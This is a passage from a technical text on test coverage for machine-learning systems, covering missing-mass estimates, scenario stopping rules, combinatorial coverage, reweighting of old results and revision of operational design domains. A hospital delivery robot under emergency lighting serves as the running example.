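A condition is absent from *n* − 1 runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the sum is exactly the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 runs. The expected missing mass after *n* runs is slightly smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an upper limit of 1/*n* on this average error.

The observed frequencies alone cannot provide such an estimate. If the makers took each condition's share of the runs as its probability, the shares would add up to 100% and leave nothing for conditions that had not appeared. Lee and Böhme (2024) point out in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that this overstates the probability of the conditions that did appear, and that the bias is greatest for the rarest.

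If the makers have 10,000 runs and 37 conditions occurred exactly once, the missing mass is about 37/10,000, or 0.37%. About one further run in 270 will be in a condition that they have never recorded. To put a margin on this, they also need *f*₂, the number of conditions seen exactly twice. For large *n*, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average squared error is approximately

(1/*n*) × [2*f*₂/*n* + (*f*₁/*n*)(1 − *f*₁/*n*)]

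If *f*₂ is 20, the typical error is about 0.09 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between 0.2% and 0.55%. More elaborate estimators can narrow this range slightly. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to construct an estimator for each sample, and the average squared error of these estimators was about 80% of Good–Turing's.

The estimate does not identify the missing conditions or show how dangerous they are. The makers also wouldn't gain much by writing tests for the 37 conditions they have seen once. By a similar argument, those conditions will make up about 2*f*₂/*n* of further runs, or 0.4% in this example. The new tests would cover that 0.4%, but the unseen 0.37% would remain. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly warns that if there is a long tail of rare surprises, developers of a driverless car who only drive it and fix failures as they occur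 may never make it acceptably safe.

### A stopping rule for scenario types

Testers may prefer to ask when they can stop looking for new types of scenario. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as the coupon-collector problem, the problem of estimating how many random packets of stickers a collector must buy before the set is likely to be complete. Here the stickers are scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and the packets are stretches of recorded driving.

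The testers calculate how often each known type occurs. They then add an imaginary undiscovered type with probability *p*_new, and reduce the other probabilities in proportion so that the total is still 1. A computer simulation draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The results give the number of samples, *S*, needed to have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including every type. If the testers already have more than *S* samples and have found no new type, they can stop.

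When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the number of samples needed depends almost entirely on how rare it is. The chance of missing it in *S* samples is (1 − *p*_new)^*S*, which falls to 5% when *S* is about 3/*p*_new. A type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios therefore requires about 3,000 samples. In simulations, Hauer and colleagues found that 2,991 samples were needed with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45, and concluded that the number of known types made little difference.

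In the main example given by Hauer and colleagues, the testers have 50,000 samples of motorway driving and 45 known types. They need 46,561 samples to find a type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the 99% level, so they can stop collecting. For a type with a probability of 1 in 100,000, they would need 512,982. Hauer and colleagues read the first result as a 99% probability that no such type exists. Strictly, it means that if such a type existed, a collection of this size would have included it with 99% probability.

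The motorway figures in this example are fictional, as are three of the four sets of frequencies in the paper. The fourth is based on American driving data with six scenario types. Its 1,000 samples were well short of the 3,063 needed at the 95% level to find a type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios. The people who compiled the data had also defined the six types in advance and assigned every recording to one of them, which, as Hauer and colleagues acknowledge, made it impossible to discover a seventh.

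The stopping rule sets an upper limit on how common any one missing type is likely to be. Many missing types, each too rare for the rule to cover, could still add up to a substantial share of future driving. The Good–Turing estimate measures that total share.

### Conditions that arise later

Both methods assume that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on using AI to discover knowledge, applies the Good–Turing estimate only to the process currently generating the samples. The hospital's 0.37% therefore covers conditions that were possible during the 10,000 runs but did not occur. It does not cover emergency lamps that the hospital installs the following month, because emergency lighting had zero probability during those runs and could not have affected the estimate.

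The same applies to a change of place. Hauer and colleagues note that testers who keep collecting data in flat country are unlikely to find scenarios common in the mountains. More data from flat country will reduce the estimated missing mass without making the estimate any more relevant to the mountains.

The makers can use this limitation to check for changes. If nothing has changed, about 3.7 of the next 1,000 runs should be in conditions absent from the first 10,000. Fifteen such runs are unlikely to be due to chance, so the makers should then look for a change. As with tests for changed frequencies, they also need to check whether the fifteen came from a single incident.

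### How finely to divide conditions

Everything so far depends on what counts as a different condition, because a correct calculation can give very different estimates under different definitions. If the makers use only their original eight cells, each will soon have hundreds of runs, so *f*₁ and the estimated missing mass will both be zero, even during a power cut. If they record brightness, position and time to several decimal places, no two runs will be alike and the estimate will be 100%.

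Roßberg and colleagues showed how much the number of categories affects the stopping rule. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second recordings of German motorway traffic into categories, repeated this with different numbers of categories, and calculated how many samples they would need at the 95% level.

| Categories in use | To find a type with probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
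|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For a type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, the 9,841 recordings are more than enough with 64 categories but less than a third of what is needed with 128. Roßberg and colleagues say that this contradicts Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of categories makes little difference. The two findings disagree less than they appear to, because most of the increase in the recordings needed comes from categories with only one or two recordings, which a finer division creates. A category with one recording in 9,841 takes about 29,500 samples to find again at the 95% level. When the imaginary type is rarer than any known category, as in the last column, the number of categories hardly matters.

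The jump is partly an artefact of the rule, which calculates how many samples a fresh collection would need to include every type, even the known ones. Testers who already have an example of each known type and want to know only about missing types can use the simpler figure of 3/*p*_new. The choice of division would still matter, because a missing type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios under a coarse division may be split into five rarer types under a finer one.

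Applying this result to real roads raises two further problems. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that keeping lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, so the frequencies do not match ordinary traffic. Their network also assigns every recording to the most similar category, however poor the match, so the absence of new types is not evidence of completeness. A team that wants to use the rule needs an "unclassified" category for poor matches, and people who regularly look through it.

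### Blind-spot mass

Some conditions have appeared in the data, but too rarely to support conclusions about them. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all conditions with fewer than τ examples. At τ = 1, this is the missing mass, the total probability of conditions with no examples. At τ = 5, they obtained a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both movement data from wearable sensors and hospital admission records. They concluded that sparse coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning and that people in other fields should expect similar results.

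The hospital result comes from 275 admissions, which Pal and colleagues grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. There are thousands of such groups, so very few could have included five of the 275 patients. The exact figure is 94.9%, or 261 patients whose diagnosis was shared by fewer than five people in the data. The other 14 had one of at most two diagnoses. With a hundred times as many admissions from the same hospital and the same mix of patients, the percentage would be much lower.

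The wearable result depends on how finely the researchers divided the movements. In a public dataset of 1,533 overlapping five-second recordings from two people, they started with 14 activities. Dividing these by sensor tilt gave 44 states, and dividing those by intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose even though the recordings were the same. The 94.9% figure for wearables came from a different dataset, divided even more finely. Because the researchers could choose how finely to divide the movements, the match with the hospital figure is weak evidence of a general law.

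Their calculation also differs from their description of it. Pal and colleagues present the method as a Good–Turing estimate, but they used the observed frequencies as probabilities, so states that never appeared have no weight. At a threshold of one, this calculation always gives zero, while the Good–Turing estimate is *f*₁/*n*. At a threshold of five the difference is small. The observed frequencies give

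(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ + 3*f*₃ + 4*f*₄)/*n*

and the Good–Turing version adds only 5*f*₅/*n*. The observed frequencies give unseen states too little weight, but they give the rare states that did appear nearly as much too much. In the hospital data, at most one diagnosis can have had exactly five patients, so the correction would add no more than 5/275, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% figure would survive the correction, but the method is useless for estimating the missing mass itself.

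A system with a blind-spot mass of 95% can fail less than 95% of the time, because a model can do well in a state with few examples if the state resembles others it has learned. Pal and colleagues express overall accuracy as a weighted average of accuracy in well-supported and poorly supported states. This is true of any model, but it implies a low ceiling on overall accuracy only if the model does badly in the poorly supported states.

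The breakdown by state is more useful than the total. In one of the wearable datasets, walking had 307 recordings, above the 150 set as the threshold for enough data, but forward and backward falls had 122 each. When Pal and colleagues weighted each state by the harm that an error might cause, the falls contributed the most. The weights were only illustrative, but a list like this would help a team decide what to record or test next.

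Roßberg and colleagues say that they lack a reliable measure for finding the best number of categories, so the hospital robot's makers will probably have to revise their categories as they learn which differences affect the robot. They should therefore keep the original sensor readings as well as the labels. If they have stored the brightness of each run, they can later add "emergency lighting" as a value and look for earlier runs that belong there, which they could not do from the label "night" alone.

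## Measuring how much of the test evidence still applies

The robot's makers now know about the emergency lamps, so lighting has a third value. They also know that the mix of deliveries has changed. They need to work out which of their old results still apply and what those results imply about the robot's performance today.

### Counting untested combinations

A *t*-way combination is a choice of values for *t* of the factors. "Wet floor, night" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and doesn't specify how crowded the corridor is. The *t*-way combinatorial coverage of a test suite is the share of all possible *t*-way combinations that appear in at least one test. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives an example with four animals and three features: whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives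 in the ocean or the woods. There are 12 possible pairs of values. An orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl together cover 10 of them, so the coverage is 83%. Adding a platypus would cover one of the missing pairs, hair without live birth.

Testers count pairs because there are usually far too many cells to test. A specification with 20 factors of three values each has about 3.5 billion cells but only 1,710 pairs, and each test covers 190 pairs. The hospital robot's original specification has 12 pairs, and four runs can cover them all (dry, day, empty; dry, night, crowded; wet, day, crowded; wet, night, empty). Testers leave impossible combinations out of the count. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), two of 36 combinations break a constraint, so full coverage means covering the other 34.

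Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a related measure for comparing two sets of data. If *U* is the set of *t*-way combinations that occur in use and *T* is the set that occur in the tests, the set difference combinatorial coverage is

|*U* \ *T*| / |*U*|

This is the share of combinations in use that are absent from the tests. Despite the name, a high value is bad. A value of 0 means the tests include every combination in use, and 1 means they include none.

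With emergency lighting, the robot can encounter 16 pairs of conditions: six of floor and lighting, six of lighting and crowding, and four of floor and crowding. The four pairs that include emergency lighting are untested, so the set difference coverage is 4 of 16, or 25%.

The result depends on *t*. One of the seven single values is untested (14%), as are four of the 12 cells (33%). It also depends on which conditions have already occurred in use. If the only power cut so far came when the floors were dry and the corridors empty, the logs contain 14 pairs, two of which are untested (again 14%). The makers should probably use the 25% figure, because the lamps will eventually come on over a wet floor.

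The order of comparison matters too. Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained to classify aircraft in pictures from Southern California that did worse on pictures from Northern California. A model trained on the northern pictures did no worse on the southern ones. The northern pictures contained a larger share of the southern pairs than the southern pictures did of the northern pairs.

### When covered combinations still fail

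The old results may not apply even where the pairs are covered. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) provide a good test of this in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits, which it then recognised 99% of the time, and showed it rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and its region on a map where a second network had placed similar images close together. A rotated image counted as covered if all its pairs of values had appeared among the upright digits.

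| Rotation | Images covered | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 98% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 96% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 83% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 68% | 21% | 9% |

The measure can clearly pick out difficult cases, as Cody and colleagues conclude, but the covered images matter more to someone who wants to reuse old evidence. At 45°, the network recognised fewer than half of them, although every pair in them had appeared in the upright images. The set difference also gave little warning of the drop in accuracy. From 30° to 90°, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the upright ones stayed between 5% and 10%, while overall accuracy fell from 75% to 17%. Cody and colleagues do report a correlation with accuracy, but it is for the opposite comparison, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images.

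But rotation was not one of the factors, and only the map responded to it. When Cody and colleagues left the map out, the correlation disappeared. The hospital robot's makers would have the same problem with signal strength, which they never listed. Set difference coverage is therefore better at showing where evidence is missing than at showing that old evidence still applies.

Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find out which factors matter by retraining the model without a particular combination of them and checking whether it does worse on cases that contain that combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite pictures, image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both the share of aircraft it found and the share of its detections that were correct. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and camera tilt affected neither. A hospital that buys a finished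 robot usually can't retrain it, so it would have to rely on the robot's makers to run this test.

Another weakness is that a combination counts as covered after one test. This suits ordinary software, where a faulty combination usually fails every time, but a robot that fails on one wet run in ten will pass a single wet test 90% of the time. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended the coverage measures to include how often each combination occurs. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) did the same for training data and found that uneven frequencies sometimes improved a model's performance and sometimes made it worse, and that adding data did not always help. For test data, the makers can require a minimum number of runs before counting a combination as covered.

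### Two comparisons for driving scenarios

One of the coverage measures from de Gelder and colleagues has such a minimum built in. They sort recorded driving into scenario categories, such as another car cutting in, and attach tags for relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD), such as a truck or a car on the left. If *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and there are *l* tags and *c* categories, the coverage is

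(1/(*nlc*)) Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*))

where the sum runs over every pairing of tag and category. Each pairing earns credit up to *n* examples and none beyond that, so a thousand cars cutting in cannot make up for a missing truck.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish two types of coverage. The first compares the collected scenarios with the operational design domain (ODD). The second compares them with the driving data, to check whether the scenario categories account for everything in the recordings. One version of the second type calculates the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, and another calculates the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in one.

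The two types of coverage gave different results on drone footage of more than 40,000 km of German motorway driving. With 10 categories and 18 tags, the rarest pairing had 12 examples, so coverage of the first type was 100% for *n* = 10. But only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any scenario, because in the rest no other vehicle was doing anything the categories described. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised this figure to 100%.

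De Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as vague as "driving on a motorway" would too. The category "night" in the robot's logs is also too vague to show the emergency lamps. Neither type measures how much of the target operational domain the ODD covers. De Gelder and colleagues leave that to future research.

These percentages don't show how often the robot will be in an untested condition. The review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats that frequency as a separate quantity, called exposure. The 25% of pairs that lack evidence could occur in a tenth of the robot's runs or in one run in a million, and the makers need to know which before they can say anything about its overall success rate.

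### Reweighting old results

If only the frequencies have changed, the makers can keep all their old results and average them with new weights, as with the pictures of cats and dogs. Suppose the robot succeeds on 99% of dry runs and 90% of wet ones, and 5% of runs used to be wet. Its expected success rate was

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 90% = 98.55%

If the hospital starts mopping more often and 20% of runs are now wet, the rate becomes

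0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 90% = 97.2%

The failure rate has almost doubled, from 1.45% to 2.8%, and the makers can work this out without a single new test.

An equivalent method weights each old test by the new share of its condition divided by the old share. Each wet run then counts 0.20/0.05 = 4 times, and each dry run 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 times. These weights show why reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the makers ran 1,000 tests in the old proportions, only 50 were wet, and those 50 now have a large influence on the result, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 0.7 percentage points to 1.7. Wiesbrock warns that anyone who reweights results must also recalculate their statistical significance.

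Reweighting by floor alone works only if wet runs are otherwise the same as before. Suppose the 90% success rate on wet floors was an average of 92% by day and 82% at night, with a fifth of wet runs at night. If the extra mopping happens in the evening and half of the wet runs are now at night, success on wet floors falls to 87%. The overall rate is then 96.6%, even if the success rate on dry floors is unchanged. The makers have to reweight by floor and lighting together, which they can do only if they recorded both for every test.

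Doing this systematically requires a probability for every cell. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) proposed a specification of this kind, called a probabilistically extended ontology, and Wiesbrock developed it further in September 2026. In Wiesbrock's railway example, the modeller states how common each type of line and each kind of curve is, and that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. The specification, with its frequencies, can also serve as the fixed reference for a drift monitor.

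The method assumes that every case within a cell has the same probability of failure. Wiesbrock calls this the uniformity hypothesis and says the modeller should keep dividing the conditions until it is likely to be true. It is false for "wet floor" if the robot does worse on wet floors at night, and probably false for "night" once that includes runs under emergency lamps.

Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone has the resources to carry out the division systematically, and advises modellers to make the cells as small as they can. But smaller cells contain fewer tests. A thousand tests spread over eight cells give 125 per cell, but spread over 800 cells they give about one, which is too few to estimate a success rate. In practice, the makers will have to stop dividing earlier than the hypothesis requires, so some cells will mix easier and harder cases.

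### Cells without tests

Wiesbrock's method also requires test data for every cell with a non-negligible probability, because no weighting of the old test runs can produce a result for a condition that none of them contains. For example, if emergency lighting makes up 3% of deployment runs and none of the test runs, its weight is 0.03/0, which is undefined.

The makers can still put limits on the answer. If a share *u* of runs has no test evidence and the reweighted success rate on the rest is *s*, the overall rate lies between

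(1 − *u*)*s* and (1 − *u*)*s* + *u*

The lower limit is the overall success rate if every untested run fails, and the upper limit is the rate if every one succeeds. Suppose 3% of runs use emergency lighting and the other 97% keep the new mix of floors and the same success rates. The tested conditions then contribute 0.97 × 97.2% = 94.3%, and the emergency runs add between 0 and 3 percentage points. Overall success is therefore between about 94.3% and 97.3%. Repeating the old tests would make both limits more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

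Such a range is sometimes good enough. If the makers have promised the hospital a 94% success rate, the promise holds however badly the robot does under the lamps. If they have promised 95%, it holds as long as the robot succeeds on at least 24% of emergency runs. An engineer who knows how the robot navigates may assume this, but the report should then list it as an assumption.

Even a few tests would help. If the robot succeeded on all ten of ten representative runs under the lamps, the makers could be 95% confident that its success rate there was at least 74%, and the lower limit would rise to about 96.5%.

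Conditions that nobody has recorded (the missing mass) widen the range in the same way, each by its share of runs. A cell that accounts for 0.01% of runs can change the overall rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. That is negligible for the average, but the cell may still matter if a failure in it could knock a patient over.

### Even or proportional coverage

People who build test suites disagree about whether to cover combinations of conditions evenly or sample them in proportion to use. Supporters of even coverage argue that rare conditions may be the most dangerous. Suppose a wet floor, night lighting and a crowded corridor occur together in 0.1% of runs, and the robot fails in a fifth of them. A thousand tests sampled in proportion to use would include about one such run and have an 82% chance of showing no failure of this kind. A thousand tests spread evenly over the eight original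 cells would include 125 such runs and about 25 failures. Because the problem lowers the overall success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, a team that looked only at the average would not notice it.

Supporters of proportional sampling reply that a customer who hears "99% reliable" expects the system to succeed 99% of the time in use. A test suite split evenly across conditions doesn't measure this. If half of the robot's tests were in wet conditions, its raw score would be 94.5%, although it succeeded on 98.55% of runs in the original mix. Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial testing was designed for software with bugs that programmers can find and fix. A learned system will always make some errors, so the important measure is how often it makes them where it is used.

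Wiesbrock and Großmann tested this with a network that classifies pedestrians' features in pictures. Its developers reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. A test set spread evenly over the combinations gave a clearly different result. One that matched the frequency of each value came much closer to the developers' figure, and one that also modelled the dependencies between values came closer still. It made little difference whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from public statistics and the researchers' own experience, which is encouraging for teams that have only rough estimates. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, likewise found that the make-up of the test data significantly affects the results.

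But Wiesbrock and Großmann judged each test set by how well it reproduced the developers' average. Their experiment is good evidence that proportional sampling gives valid averages. They did not compare how many serious faults each method found, and finding such faults is the main reason for covering combinations evenly.

Europe's aviation safety agency asks for both. Developers have to show that their data are complete, meaning that they span the ODD, and representative, meaning that they follow the expected distribution. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, show how far apart the two can be. They divided the height difference between two aircraft into 100 bins, and simulated encounters filled 89.65% of them. They then compared the share *Q* of the data in each bin with the share *P* that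 they expected, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It came to 1.04, and they rated anything from 0.5 upwards as "Fail".

This rating is less serious than it looks. The divergence is infinite if any expected bin is empty, for the same reason that reweighting fails there, so Stefani and colleagues gave each empty bin a share of one in a million. With natural logarithms, an empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds 0.09 to the result, whereas a share of one in a billion would make it add 0.16. By a second measure, Cramér's V, the same data rated "Good". Stefani and colleagues also based the expected distribution on expert assumptions and took the data from earlier experiments with a different purpose.

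The mismatch arose because most of the simulated aircraft were within 500 feet of each other vertically, whereas the expected distribution extended to 2,800 feet. Aircraft at nearly the same height are presumably the most likely to collide, so a team looking for dangerous failures might well want this concentration. A team estimating how the system performs over all its encounters would have to correct for it.

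Even supporters of proportional sampling make exceptions. Wiesbrock imagines a system that detects people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate and people with light skin at a hundredth of it. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate is about at the limit, but the system exceeds the limit for people with dark skin. Wiesbrock therefore wants the requirement to hold for each group separately, so each group needs enough tests of its own, however rare it is.

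The dispute is partly about reporting, because the makers can choose tests in one proportion and weight the results in another. An even suite gives a valid overall rate after reweighting, provided that every cell has tests and the makers know how common each cell is. What remains is a disagreement about how to spend a limited number of tests, and here a change in conditions favours even coverage. These are the 95% margins of error for the robot's overall success rate after 1,000 tests:

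| Tests | 5% of runs wet | 20% of runs wet |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the old mix (50 wet) | ±0.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| Even (500 wet) | ±0.8 points | ±0.9 points |

The proportional suite is slightly more precise than the even one if nothing changes, but about half as precise after the mopping increases. The most precise division for any given mix makes the number of tests in each cell proportional to the cell's share of runs times the standard deviation of its results. For the robot, this is about 140 wet tests under the old mix and 430 under the new. Makers who expect the mix to change, but don't know how, would lose little precision by testing wet floors far more often than the robot currently encounters them.

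## Revising the specification and its tests

A revision starts when someone responsible for the specification learns that it no longer matches the hospital. In this case, a porter reports after the first power cut that the robot kept making deliveries under the emergency lamps. The makers then have to restrict the robot's use, change the specification, work out what else the change affects, run new tests, and get the new version approved and released. Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, reviewed standards, industry reports and research, and found that engineers need methods for managing changes to an operational design domain (ODD) but have few.

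### Trigger and interim restriction

The porter's report should lead to a review even if nobody thinks it important at the time. A revision trigger is an event or threshold, fixed in advance, that requires someone to review the specification. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions, list its triggers, such as model updates and changes in the scope of deployment. The safety case should also state when the argument no longer holds. With triggers alone, the makers would know that they had to review the specification but not whether the robot could keep working in the meantime.

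The robot should stay out of use under the lamps until its makers have evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats departures from the ODD as inevitable in open surroundings and requires the vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition" when it leaves the ODD. The vehicle's developers have to show that it classifies the conditions correctly, recognises that they are outside the ODD, and then carries out the manoeuvre. The hospital robot can't yet classify the conditions correctly, because it logs the lamps as "night". For now, porters will have to switch it off during a power cut. They also need to know where to leave it, since a robot in the middle of a dim corridor could block an evacuation.

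### Writing the new condition down

If a power cut changes only the light, the makers just need to add "emergency" as a third value of lighting. But a power cut may also stop the lifts and the wireless network. If these always fail when the emergency lamps come on, the makers can record that as a relation between conditions. If the hospital also switches the lamps on for monthly checks, while the lifts still work, the specification needs mains power as a separate factor.

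*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* describes the advantages of writing all this in a machine-readable file. Engineers use Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files, to write a template that lists the factors and their permitted values, and they fill it in for each system. Software then rejects any value that the template does not allow. In the paper's driving example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide. The engineer has to choose which side of the road cars drive on, because the template gives no default. Test software can read the same file, so it could list the new cells automatically once someone has added "emergency".

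The specifications in the paper are restrictive, which means that only the listed conditions are inside the ODD. Under such a specification, the emergency lamps were outside the robot's ODD from the day the hospital installed them. A permissive specification, which includes any condition not explicitly excluded, would have left the lamps inside the ODD until someone thought to exclude them.

### Tracing what the change affects

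Change impact analysis means "identifying the potential consequences of a change", a definition that *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017) takes from the software engineer Bohner. It relies on trace links, which record which documents depend on which. Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a prototype that links each element of a system's surroundings to the hazards and safety requirements that depend on it. When an element changes, an algorithm follows the links and lists the requirements that need attention.

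For the robot, lighting might be linked to the hazard of failing to detect a person, that hazard to a requirement to detect people three metres away, and that requirement to a set of detection tests. The makers would have to review the hazard, the requirement and the tests. The tests of wheel grip are not linked to lighting, so their results would appear to remain valid.

Fraunhofer IESE also groups elements under shared concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", so that engineers can compare different places. If they moved a warehouse vehicle onto public roads, they could check whether requirements written to protect warehouse workers also protect pedestrians. The institute says the method reduces rework but gives no figures.

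Following links finds only the dependencies that someone has recorded, so *Ontology-supported Design Parameter Management for Change Impact Analysis* (2026) adds experts' knowledge of how design parameters affect requirements and one another. For example, an expert might know that the robot's camera needs a longer exposure in dim light, which blurs the picture unless the robot slows down. Changing the robot's speed also changes its braking distance, so the makers may have to review the grip tests after all.

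The links also take a lot of work to maintain. According to *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021), engineers maintained them by hand and had to review every fault tree and table of possible failures in full after each modification.

The analysis produces a list of tests to run. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a minor change may need only targeted regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that nothing has broken. A change in exposure to hazards may require re-evaluating the whole system. Emergency lighting probably changes exposure to hazards, because patients and staff may be leaving in a hurry when the lamps are on.

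### How many tests a new condition needs

Suppose the makers want to show that the robot bumps into a person or an obstacle in less than 0.5% of runs under the lamps. They can use the same calculation as for a missing scenario type. If the true rate were 3/*n*, the robot would have only about a 5% chance of completing *n* independent runs without a bump. If it does complete *n* independent runs without one, the makers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

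If there are no bumps in 300 runs, the rate is below about 1%, and if there are none in 600, it is below about 0.5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the makers would need 3,000 runs without a bump. A single bump in *n* runs raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need about 950 runs instead of 600 to support the 0.5% claim.

The makers do 300 runs in each of the four emergency cells. On dry floors, the robot doesn't bump into anything in 600 runs. This supports the 0.5% claim for an even mix of empty and crowded corridors, but only a 1% claim for each kind of corridor separately. On wet floors, it bumps into something in 24 of 600 runs, or 4%.

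The 3/*n* rule assumes the runs are independent. If bumps depend mainly on how the lamps light each corridor, 15 runs in each of 20 corridors may provide only as much evidence as 20 independent runs. The upper limit would then be 14% instead of 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for some dependence by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

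The makers also have to report any series of runs that they abandon. A robot that bumps into something in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing a series of 300 without a bump, but it will eventually succeed if they keep starting again. If they modify the robot after a bump, the earlier runs are evidence about the previous version.

Old results can sometimes reduce the number of new tests needed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine failure-free driving in winter and summer, if the assessors have reason to think that summer is no worse than winter. In their example, the assessors are 90% confident of this and 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The method finds the lowest confidence in the summer safety claim that is consistent with these beliefs and the driving record. In the example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120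 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

These figures are rough. For 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper reports a lowest confidence of 84.4%, but a case that fits all the stated beliefs can give 82.7%. The method is also unlikely to help the hospital, because dim emergency lamps are probably worse for the robot than ordinary night lighting.

### Approval, version record and release

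The makers could respond to the wet-floor results by slowing the robot down, fitting it with a headlamp, or keeping it off wet floors when the lamps are on. The results don't show which is best. In *Towards Enriching Design-Time Models with Evidence from Simulation and Operational Activities*, da Silva Oliveira, Deantoni and Ferry (2026) want a person to approve such changes because a design document includes people's intentions and compromises, and because several changes may fit the same evidence.

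In the workflow of da Silva Oliveira and colleagues, engineers write down the question, the evidence they need and how they will interpret it before they collect any data. They then propose a change, together with its evidence and the conditions in which it is valid. If a reviewer accepts the proposal, the engineers check that it does not conflict with the rest of the design before they save it as a new version, with links to the evidence, the decision and the check. The researchers tried the workflow on a simulated robot that follows signs, so they have shown that it is feasible with simulation data but not yet with data from use.

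The hospital robot's reviewers approve emergency lighting on dry floors and exclude it on wet ones. The version record should state what changed and why, the evidence for the change, the software it applies to, and who approved it. The makers also keep the old specification, because anyone reading last year's test report needs to know what "all eight cells" meant.

The exclusion has no effect unless the robot can recognise both the lamps and a wet floor, so the makers have to update and test its sensors before releasing it. They can release it in stages, perhaps starting with one ward and a porter standing by. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of staged release for autonomous vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping. Deployment is limited at first to contain the risk, and safe operation then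 provides evidence for stronger predictions about the next period.

### Boundaries derived from operating data

The robot's makers wrote its specification by hand. Christensen and colleagues instead derive one from records of operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as brightness and the number of people in a corridor. After removing near-duplicates, their method gives each remaining point *x*ᵢ a score that is 1 at the point itself and falls with distance:

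αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ)²/σᵢₖ)

The sum runs over the measured conditions *k*, and σᵢₖ determines how quickly the score falls. It falls more slowly around points that have close neighbours than around isolated ones. The method then combines the scores into a membership function:

α(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

If two nearby points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give almost nothing, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the ODD if its combined score is at least a threshold ζ. The engineers set ζ using records they have set aside, so that a future record of the same kind has at most a chosen chance, such as 10%, of falling outside the ODD. If they also supply examples of forbidden conditions, the method narrows the scores of nearby points until each example has a combined score below a low limit.

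Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded points. The true limits of the ODD were known, so they could check the method on a million test conditions. At the chosen thresholds, more than 99% of the conditions it accepted were inside the true ODD. Accepting every condition would have given 79% and 74%. But the method accepted only 59% and 46% of the conditions inside the true ODD, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of it.

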